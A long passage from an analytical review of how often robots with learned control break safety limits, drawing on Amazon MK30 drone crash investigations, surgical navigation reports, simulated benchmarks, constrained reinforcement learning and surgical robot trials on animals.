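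Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed. This is plausible, since robots became more common over the same period, but the data can't separate it from other explanations. The state system insures only about two thirds of Ohio's workers, and financially strong employers may insure themselves. If large car plants left the system, claims would fall even if their robots injured just as many people.

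Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a trained network controlled the robot, and Layne notes that most of his cases appeared to involve traditional industrial machines. Many humanoid robots do use learned control, but reports of their mishaps have so far given little detail about the cause. A 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint mentions one that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots.

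That is only weak evidence of safety. The makers have an interest in the answer, and many humanoids do not yet work close to people. At an auto-parts factory, Agility, an Oregon company, keeps its robots inside a Plexiglas cage. A video of a mishap cannot show whether the movement came from a learned policy, a programmed routine or a person with a remote control. Finding out would require an independent examination of the robot's logs.

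### Amazon's delivery drones

Drone crashes in the United States can leave a much better record, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some of them and drones usually log their flights. Several of the best-documented cases involve the MK30, Amazon's six-propeller delivery drone. It takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops packages from about 4 metres.

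On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, was landing after a practice delivery when it cut power to all six propellers at 66 metres above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 56 metres. Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing NTSB documents, traces the crashes to faulty readings from the drones' lidar, which measures height by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The readings led the software to register that the drones had landed, so it stopped the propellers, which is the correct action once a drone is on the ground.

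The failure therefore began in the altitude estimate. The landing plan and the rule for when to stop the propellers were both sound. A separate check on the rule would also have approved the command to stop them if it had used the same estimate.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's entry for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The trigger for the false reading is less certain. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that the drones were flying in light rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Amazon's engineers could have found a rain-related fault by testing the update in wet weather, but if there was no rain, the new software could fail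 in dry air too, which would be more worrying.

The older MK27 might have avoided the crashes. According to Bloomberg's sources, it had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that pushed in on touchdown. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates touchdown with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least two are wrong is

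3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about 3p² when p is small. If p is 1 in 1,000, voting reduces the chance of a false landing to about 3 in a million. Real sensors are not fully independent (mud could jam both switches, for example), but whatever confuses a laser is unlikely to push in a metal prong at the same moment.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. The company also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 now uses multiple inputs so that a single bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. It declined to describe how this works, so outsiders cannot check how independent those inputs are.

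Two Amazon drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests of the same software upgrade. A failure-rate estimate should probably not count the crashes as independent, because drones that run the same software can have the same faults, and a rare condition that affects one may affect every drone nearby. Amazon later found that dust in the Arizona desert could also disturb altitude readings, and it paused commercial flights from January to April 2025.

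A crash at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, during that pause, is harder to classify. Amazon was testing how the MK30 makes an emergency landing. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone above it, descended and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

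The MK30 descended to avoid one obstacle and flew into another, the cart. This may have been a bad plan, but it is unclear from the report whether the drone had detected the cart. If it had, the planner chose a path through a known obstacle; otherwise, descending was a reasonable response to the only danger in the state estimate. Because the test was deliberately difficult, it is also weak evidence of how often this would happen on an ordinary delivery.

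On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones making commercial flights near Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same construction crane. According to the NTSB's factual account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an Amazon ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 and saw no obstructions. The crane's crew set it up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone struck the boom at 9:49, before Amazon's next scan, which normally took place at about midday.

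The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 metres above the ground, and the drone's planned altitude was about 61 metres. If both figures were right, the drone would have cleared the top by only about a metre. The crane operator estimated that both impacts were lower, at 46 to 50 metres, and the factual account does not explain the difference.

The other drone left the delivery centre at 9:56, about seven minutes after the first one stopped recording. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), it turned east towards the crane and dropped from about 61 metres to 18 in four seconds. It lost contact 49 metres beyond the crane, so at least the end of this descent probably came after it hit the crane. Nobody was hurt, but both drones were badly damaged and a battery caught fire.

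The survey that showed a clear route was nearly three hours old, so the drones were in effect acting on an outdated estimate of their surroundings. A crane that takes half an hour to set up can block a route for hours before the next daily scan. The NTSB's factual accounts do not cover what the drones' own sensors detected, which matters because onboard obstacle detection should catch what a survey misses. They also do not cover why the loss of one drone did not keep the next one on the ground. Amazon's response, as quoted by DroneDJ, was to add visual inspections for obstructions such as cranes. More frequent inspections would reduce the time an obstruction goes unnoticed, but a crane could still go up between them.

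The NTSB may not investigate less serious incidents. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery, then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. FLYING reports that the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB judged that the incident did not meet its threshold for investigation. The drone reached a safe state after the contact, so this was a partial success as well as a violation. It would be useful to know how often MK30s narrowly miss cables, but nobody outside Amazon has that figure.

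Outsiders also cannot work out a crash rate. FLYING found that Amazon had published no delivery total since it passed 100 deliveries in 2023. Six damaged or destroyed drones would be a much higher rate over 10,000 flights than over a million. No one was injured in these incidents, partly because of where they happened. At a drone show in Orlando, Florida, five days after the Pendleton crashes, several small drones lost control and one hit a child in the face and chest. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the child's injuries as serious.

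### Surgical navigation and AI device recalls

Older adverse-event reports on surgical robots mostly concern machines that a surgeon steers directly. They can reveal instruments that break inside a patient or cause electrical burns, but offer little evidence about automated planning, because the surgeon chooses the movements. Reports on navigation systems, which show surgeons where their tools are inside the body, come closest to a record of learned software guiding an instrument.

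In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of one such system, TruDi, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use in sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker at the time, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Before then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were.

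The alleged injuries included a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture at the base of the skull, and two strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. The two stroke patients sued in Texas. One of them alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments, and that he did not know he was near the artery. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not independently verify the patients' claims.

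Reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), but the increase proves little about the software. Reuters does not give the number of operations in either period, and if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, while many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA. The two stroke cases are not fully independent, because the same surgeon performed both operations.

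The alleged errors also do not match what the machine learning was supposed to do. Acclarent described software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the alleged injuries, however, involved the displayed position of the instruments, which navigation systems generally calculate by tracking the instrument and aligning its coordinates with a scan of the patient. An error in either step could mislead a surgeon even if the machine learning worked perfectly.

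The learned software could still have contributed. A wrongly labelled structure could make a correctly placed instrument appear safe, and a software update can affect parts it was not meant to change, as the MK30 update may have done. To find out whether the software contributed, investigators would need the recorded instrument positions, the patient's scan and the software version from each operation, so that they could replay the case with the machine learning switched on and off. The FDA's reports are not designed to establish cause and may be incomplete, so they cannot replace this test.

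Recalls are another kind of evidence, because they normally follow a decision that something about a product needs correcting. In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 182 recalls to 60 medical devices that use AI, according to Reuters. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, which Reuters says was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

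That result is a reason to doubt how much testing these devices had before they reached patients. It does not show how often patients were harmed or that the AI was faulty, since a device that contains a neural network can also have a bad cable or a misprinted label. Many AI devices analyse images or heart signals and never guide an instrument, so the result applies only indirectly to a surgical machine that moves by itself.

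### Wrong estimates and bad plans

These cases are too few and too unusual to give reliable proportions, but they can be sorted by the kind of violation and by what seems to have gone wrong first.

| Case | Kind of violation | What went wrong first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, 1979 | Collision | No account taken of the person in the rack | Probable from the description |
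| Two MK30s at Pendleton, December 2024 | Loss of lift | Altitude estimate | NTSB finding |
| MK30 and cart, February 2025 | Collision, then loss of control | Estimate or plan | NTSB found that the drone failed to keep clear, but not why |
| Two MK30s and crane, October 2025 | Collision | Outdated survey of obstacles | Well-documented sequence, no finding of cause |
| MK30 and cable, November 2025 | Collision | Unknown | No NTSB investigation |
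| Two strokes after TruDi operations, 2022 and 2023 | Entry into a forbidden region | Displayed instrument position | Alleged in lawsuits and denied |

Of the nine accidents in the table, only the two in December 2024 have an official finding that points to a wrong state estimate. Five more probably or allegedly began with a wrong, outdated or missing estimate. The crash into the cart is the only one plausibly caused by a bad plan, and even that is uncertain. On this evidence, accurate state estimates matter at least as much as good decisions for preventing accidents.

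This conclusion has limits, because engineers could also call the December crashes a planning failure. Well-designed software might require more than one sensor's reading before stopping the propellers, especially when the drone had been 60 metres up a moment earlier. The crane collisions could likewise count as bad planning by Amazon, which chose to fly so low with only two scans a day. Whether an accident counts as a wrong estimate or a bad plan depends partly on how much doubt the planner should have allowed for.

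Bad plans are also scarce in these records because few learned planners were in use when most of the accidents happened. Programmed robots follow paths that people have already checked, so when they hit somebody, it is usually because their surroundings have changed. A learned planner can produce a bad movement even when the state estimate is correct. The records are therefore poor evidence that learned planners rarely make bad plans.

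Future accidents may be harder to sort by cause. Investigators could trace the December crashes because the MK30's software calculated an altitude, used it to register a landing, and then issued a command. A policy that turns camera images directly into actions may never calculate a separate position for a worker's hand. After an injury, its log might contain only the images and the motor commands, so investigators couldn't tell from it whether the network missed the hand or detected it and moved anyway. They could rerun the network on the same images with the hand moved or removed, and see whether its action changes. If the policy samples its actions, they would also need the random noise from that moment, which is available only if the robot recorded it at the time.

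## How often learned policies break limits in benchmark experiments

Benchmarks provide some of the evidence about learned planners that accident records lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually simulated, on which researchers can run many policies thousands of times without hurting anyone. The usual score is the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, regardless of what it touched. In 2025 and 2026, several groups also counted how often policies broke limits, and found many violations in successful runs.

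### Collisions on the way to the goal

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six navigation agents, policies that steer a simulated robot through a building by following written directions. The agents range from simple networks published in 2020 to recent vision-language-action models. The benchmark, VLN-SAFE, has 1,839 episodes. At each step the agent moves forward, turns or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of its goal, and fails if it has not stopped after 500 actions.

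When an agent walks into a wall, the simulator normally slides it along the surface, so it still makes some progress. Pham and colleagues also ran every episode with sliding switched off, so a forward command into a wall left the agent roughly where it was.

| Agent | Success with sliding (%) | Successes with contact, sliding (%) | Success without sliding (%) | Successes with contact, no sliding (%) |
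|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 56.8 | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 40.2 | 41.5 | 31.8 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 17.6 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 40.9 | 12.1 | 23.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 41.5 | 10.4 | 20.9 |

With sliding enabled, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact, depending on the agent. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successful runs with contact. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the run, so these were not just bumps near the goal. Without sliding, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav dropped from first place to third. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on this simulator setting, but only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether sliding was enabled.

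The measured contact rate depends just as much on how researchers detect contact. Some earlier software counted a collision only if the agent failed to move, which misses most contact when the agent can slide. By that measure, 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes included contact, compared with 41.7% using contact data directly from the simulator.

Even the direct report leaves out much of a real collision because the simulator has no rigid-body physics. It maps the floor area where a cylinder the size of the robot fits, and shortens any movement that would leave this area. Every shortened movement counts as a "contact", so a light brush against a door frame counts the same as a head-on impact, and the simulator records no force or speed for either. The results are good evidence that agents often steer into obstacles, but they cannot show how much damage a real robot would do.

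### Robot arms that finish the task but break a limit

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with robot arms, in simulators that do calculate contact forces. They ran 24 policies on tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked each run against up to eight limits. A run broke a limit if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, or the arm pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm or tilted a carried object by more than 15°. Fifteen of the tabletop policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one.

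More capable policies were not necessarily safer. Among five kitchen policies that started from the same conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of runs within all limits stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. A plausible explanation from Fan and colleagues is that the training of these policies penalises errors in the robot's actions or final position, but not contact force or a knocked-over cup.

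The absolute rates depend on how strict the limits are. A 6 mm push would be harmless in most kitchens. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so either the task requires the contact or the limit is too tight for it. The 200-newton force limit, however, is well above the 140 newtons of sustained force that ISO/TS 15066 permits on a hand, so a run that passes this benchmark could still hurt a person. The ranking of the policies is more reliable, since it changed little when the researchers made the limits up to twice as strict or two and a half times as loose.

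### Predicting collisions and vetoing them

A simple way to prevent collisions would be to stop a policy whenever its confidence appears low. Pham and colleagues tested whether the scores that the agents assign to their options predict a collision within the next three actions. They measured the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen risky decision above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

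The agents' own scores reached 0.30 to 0.67, and the same score could indicate higher risk for one agent and lower risk for another. Depth measurements, which show how far away the nearest surface is, reached 0.76 to 0.83. A record of where the agent had already become stuck reached 0.86 to 0.98, although it cannot predict the first collision at a new spot. Choosing a different option from the agent's own list would seldom have helped, because at most 4% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the agent had scored nearly as highly.

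Pham and colleagues therefore built a veto from depth and movement history. It records each position and heading from which a forward step moved the agent less than 1 cm, and blocks repeats of that step. It also blocks any step that would end with less than 5 cm of clearance. After blocking a step, it turns the agent to the nearest clear heading, tries one step and returns control to the policy. The veto required no retraining.

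With sliding off, the veto removed 62% to 98% of collision steps across five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Most of the extra successes came from agents that had kept pushing against the same obstacle until they ran out of time or decisions. With sliding on, success rates barely changed, but the share of all runs that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

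These are large gains for such a simple device, but many successes still included contact. For three of the five agents, the share of successes with contact rose when sliding was off, from 18% to 41% for StreamVLN. The veto allowed many runs to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and such runs had often already hit something.

Tests on ETP-R1 separated the effects of the two rules. Blocking only repeated steps gave the full gain in success, but collision-free successes stayed at 29.1% of runs. Adding the depth rule raised them to 39.2%. When the researchers replaced both rules with perfect knowledge of the simulator's map, the figure reached 61.3%, so the main weakness was in detecting obstacles rather than steering away from them. The veto cannot guarantee that the agent avoids collisions, because it lets a step through after three depth vetoes in a row to avoid trapping the agent.

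### Training with a budget for violations

Another approach is to change the policy so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as 1 for every time step with a collision, and a budget d. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d,

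where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

A common way to solve this is to give violations a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy learns to maximise reward − λ × cost, and after each batch of runs the software adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the runs exceed the budget, violations become more expensive. If they stay below it, violations become cheaper and the policy can take more risks for the sake of the task.

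Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which completes the task in 90% of runs and causes a collision in 30%, or a detour, which completes it in 60% and never causes a collision. Each completed task earns a reward of 1, and the robot may average at most 0.1 collisions per run. The best policy takes the shortcut in one run out of three. It averages 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 collisions per run, exactly the limit, and completes 70% of its tasks. A penalty of λ = 1 per collision makes the two routes equally good, because 0.9 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.6.

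This policy satisfies the constraint, even though one run in ten includes a collision. Further training would not remove these collisions, because the budget allows them and avoiding them would lower the reward. A budget of zero would rule out the shortcut in this example, but no policy can meet that budget when every available action carries some small risk.

*VLSA* (2025), which introduced a guard called AEGIS, calls for explicit limits that apply while the robot is running, because reinforcement learning on its own typically treats safety as a soft objective rather than a hard constraint.

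### What safety training has achieved

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model that controls a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes. It counted a violation when, for example, the robot got stuck in a corner, damaged fragile objects near its target or touched a hot stove. It set the limit at 20% of the violations recorded for FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of violations per run.

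| Training method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC-DINOv2) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with violations subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, violations fell by 84% compared with FLaRe, and success rose slightly. That is a substantial improvement, but a robot that commits eight violations each time it fetches something is far from ready for a home. The violation budget was also set relative to FLaRe's results, not by judging how many violations would be acceptable. For finding an object, the budget was about 2.3 violations per run because FLaRe had averaged 11.6 at the end of training.

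The safer behaviour depended on what the robot encountered in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the special hazards, violations while looking for an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run. Changing the colours in the scene raised violations on the fetching task to 15.3.

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to train a robot policy without real-world collisions. A video model predicts what the camera would see after each proposed action, and a second network estimates the probability of contact. These networks still need examples of collisions, which came from simulation. The researchers tested the trained policy on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that places obstacles near the objects an arm has to move. The collision rates below are averages of the 16 per-task results.

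| Method | Task success (%) | Success without collision (%) | Runs with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation of collision-free runs | 52.1 | 39.0 | 36.1 |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1 | 39.9 | 38.6 |
| WoVR, video model, reward only | 50.6 | 37.6 | 40.5 |
| WMPO, video model, reward only | 60.6 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 28.8 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 27.3 |

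AEGIS, the sixth baseline, had collisions in only 18.5% of runs but completed just 32.4% of tasks. SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA came mostly from completing more tasks, since their collision rates were almost the same. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions that neither method had trained on, the two had equal rates of safe success, and SafeVLA collided in slightly fewer runs (24.1%, against 26.3% for SafeDojo).

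SafeDojo's results also illustrate the problem with an average budget. Its cost for a run is the mean of the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and its budget is 0.2. The selected policy's predicted cost averaged 0.101, about half the budget, yet more than a quarter of test runs included a collision. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the predicted budget does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

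Safe success also depended heavily on the initial value of the penalty weight λ. On one task, it was 38% with an initial λ of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so λ had little time to adjust from a poor initial value.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid constantly trading reward against cost. It estimates which states are still safe, then trains the policy to pursue the task in those states and to recover when it nears an unsafe one. Across five benchmarks, it reports an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's, though some violations remain.

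### Language models that plan sequences of steps

Some robots use a language model to choose the order of steps, while other software carries out each movement. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow safety rules written in a formal planning language. One rule is that no block may ever rest on a fragile block. A program can check exactly whether a plan follows these rules by going through it step by step.

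The models learned from 500 verified plans in each of four settings: stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with grippers and tightening nuts. They then produced plans for another 500 problems per setting, and the checker graded those plans. A plan that broke a safety rule always scored lower than a safe plan that failed to reach the goal.

On 50 new problems per setting, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, produced successful plans in 88% to 100% of cases, up from 0% to 2% before training. One of its 200 plans broke a safety rule, compared with eight after the first stage of training alone. After full training, the smaller Llama-8B produced four unsafe plans in 200. GPT-5 Nano, a commercial model without this training, succeeded on 18% of the block problems and 20% of the ferry problems.

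The checker stops at the first error, so it misses any safety violation that comes after a different kind of error. When Fan and colleagues described the problems in ordinary English instead of the formal language, Qwen3-14B's violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%. Operators are more likely to give instructions in English, so 4% is probably the better guide to practical use.

### The case for safety training

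One reason to train a planner for safety, even when a program checks every plan, is that the checker can only reject bad plans and the robot still needs a good one. Fan and colleagues combined their models with a checker that sends faulty plans back for another attempt. The untrained model needed an average of 4.13 retries and solved 25% of the problems, while the trained model needed 1.16 and solved 97.5%. A checker that rarely has to intervene also interrupts the work less, and any flaw in it has fewer chances to cause a failure.

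The other argument concerns hazards that nobody can write down as a formula. An engineer can define a minimum distance to a wall, but defining when a knife is too close to the edge of a table, or when a pile of glasses is too unstable to reach past, is much harder. People can still recognise such cases and label examples. *ShieldVLA* removes the need for manual labels by having a vision-language model score scenes against written criteria. The scoring model's mistakes then carry over to the policy, which is not penalised for hazards the model overlooks.

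Both arguments support combining training with a guard. The remaining collision rates are far too high to rely on training alone where one violation could cause serious injury.

### What the simulators leave out

Contact force matters most for injury, but it is what simulators model least reliably. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics engine in their benchmark, calculates contact once per time step and so smooths out short, sharp impacts. In their tabletop tests, the typical force violation lasted a single control step. SafeDojo's training labels record only whether contact happened, so its policy isn't trained to choose a gentle touch over a hard blow.

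Simulated joints also don't wear out. In a real arm, gears develop play, brakes weaken and cables stretch, which can lengthen the stopping distance even if the policy stays the same. The tests rarely include sensor faults either. Zhang and colleagues varied colour, lighting and materials, but this doesn't show how a policy handles a dirty lens or a frozen image. The veto in VLN-SAFE relies on accurate depth and position readings, and Pham and colleagues note that drift in the position estimate could weaken it. Two Amazon drones crashed because of this kind of fault, when their sensors gave false altitude readings.

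Neither VLN-SAFE nor SafeVLA-Bench has any people in its scenes, so the violation rates in this section cover only walls, furniture and objects. They don't measure how often the same policies would injure someone, which also depends on how close people come, how they react and how hard the robot hits them. A benchmark can add simulated people, but they move in ways a programmer expects, while a real worker may reach into the gripper to free a jammed part.

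## Trials on real robots, in flight and on tissue

A trial on a real machine includes the contact, delays and worn parts that simulators approximate or leave out. But each attempt costs far more than a simulated one, so a hardware result may be based on four or eight runs, while a benchmark would use thousands. A person usually stands by to take over, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what that person did.

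### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical researchers grade robots from 0 to 5 by how much the surgeon still does. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) defines the levels as follows.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon steers every movement | The da Vinci robot in ordinary use |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon steers continuously while the robot guides or restrains the movement | Shared steering of a flexible endoscope |
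| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue to a surgeon's plan |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates plans and the surgeon selects or approves one | TSolution One, which works on bone |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in clinical use |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation without a person | None in clinical use |

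The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a count of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at level 1 autonomy and 6% were at level 3. The levels describe who makes the decisions, not how often the robot makes mistakes, so a higher level is not evidence that a robot is safer.

### Stitching pig intestine

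The best-known trials at level 3 used STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot from Johns Hopkins University, which stitches two cut ends of intestine together. Conventional software planned the stitches from a three-dimensional image, and a neural network detected when the tissue paused between breaths. An operator chose between two stitch plans. If the tissue then moved more than 3 mm, the software recommended a new plan.

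Saeidi and colleagues counted how often the operator had to reposition the needle. STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt on five samples of artificial bowel, and 66% of 86 stitches in four live pigs. The operator corrected the other 29 stitches in the pigs, once by more than 8 mm. The artificial bowel moved back and forth to imitate breathing, but it did not reproduce the swelling that made some of the pigs' tissue too large to fit between the tool's jaws. In the pigs, the tool also bent where it passed through the abdominal wall, and gas leaked from the inflated abdomen.

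Surgeons also find live tissue difficult. In the one comparison pig, a surgeon doing a conventional keyhole operation got 57% of 21 stitches right on the first try, though one animal is not enough to show that the robot was better. STAR took 62 minutes on average, while the conventional operation took 26. After a week, the joins made by both methods had healed about equally well.

The researchers also gave the operator more to do in the live pigs, including approving each firing of the needle. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the animal results come from a robot that needed human approval at the most dangerous moment. The trial also could not test a limit on the force at the tip, because STAR's force sensor sits outside the body and measures six quantities, while contact with the tissue and the abdominal wall involves at least seven unknown forces and torques.

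### Clipping and cutting with learned policies

STAR's plans came from rules that engineers wrote. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, instead trained a robot to imitate people. The robot performs one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and then cutting the bile duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder. This takes 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a starting position, where a person reloads the clip applier or changes the tool.

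SRT-H has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, the upper network processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step in words, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction such as moving the right arm to the right. Depending on the flag, the lower network receives either the step or the correction and combines it with the camera images to produce about two seconds of motion.

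The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, by two research assistants trained by a surgical resident. The assistants began some recordings from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover, so the data include positions that a flawless demonstration would not reach.

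The system then completed all 17 steps on each of eight new organs without anyone steering it, although eight trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 30%. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per operation. A video released with *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier moving toward both tubes at once before the upper network redirects it to one.

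These corrections are a strength of the design, but they also show how much it depends on being able to try again. The upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but picked the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. If the gripper misses the gallbladder, a wrong correction delays the next attempt by a few seconds, but cutting the wrong tube cannot be undone.

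In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and made less movement overall, but was about 41% slower. The instruments only imitated clipping and cutting so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue.

The organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing or bleeding. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the researchers changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dye. The dye tested whether the networks would still work after a change of colour, but not what they would do when blood from a cut artery keeps covering the view.

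The training organs were also easier to operate on than those of many patients would be. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. People dissected the rest in advance until both tubes were clearly visible, and a third robot arm held the tissue still. The policy's training recordings therefore contain no examples of crossed tubes, where a wrong cut would be more likely. A run could also count as a success if the robot completed the steps, however hard the gripper had pulled.

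### A learned policy in live rabbits

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in live rabbits. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits, and trained a policy on the recordings. On a single day, two robot arms attempted the operation once in each of four other rabbits, and the researchers measured two limits while the policy was in control. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a company in Seoul, so the trial is partly a company's report on its own technology.

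The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to select the phase: approach with the grasper, lift, approach with the cutter, or cut. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. In three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. These runs lasted between 15 and 34 seconds, and the policy was in control for about 66 seconds in all. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward posture. A separate check on joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

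| Limit | Threshold | Result under policy control |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the instrument's shaft and its entry point in the abdominal wall | Stop at 5 mm | At most 0.84 mm |
| Jaws closed while the cutting current is on | Closed at every sample | Closed in all 108 samples, over 10.8 seconds |

The first limit matters because a shaft that drifts from its entry point levers against the abdominal wall. On the same day, every measurement above 5 mm came while a person was steering the robot, but the human operators also handled other parts of the procedure, where large movements may have been more likely.

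The second result is weaker evidence about the policy than it seems, because software allowed the current to flow only after five checks, one of which was that the jaws were closed. The perfect record may therefore show that this check worked, regardless of what the policy requested. Neither limit covers how hard the grasper pulled on the appendix or how far heat spread into the surrounding tissue.

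The key presses were essential because a network meant to recognise the phase from the endoscope images agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of control steps. Because the surgeon controlled the phases, the trial could not test whether the robot would cut before it had lifted the tissue.

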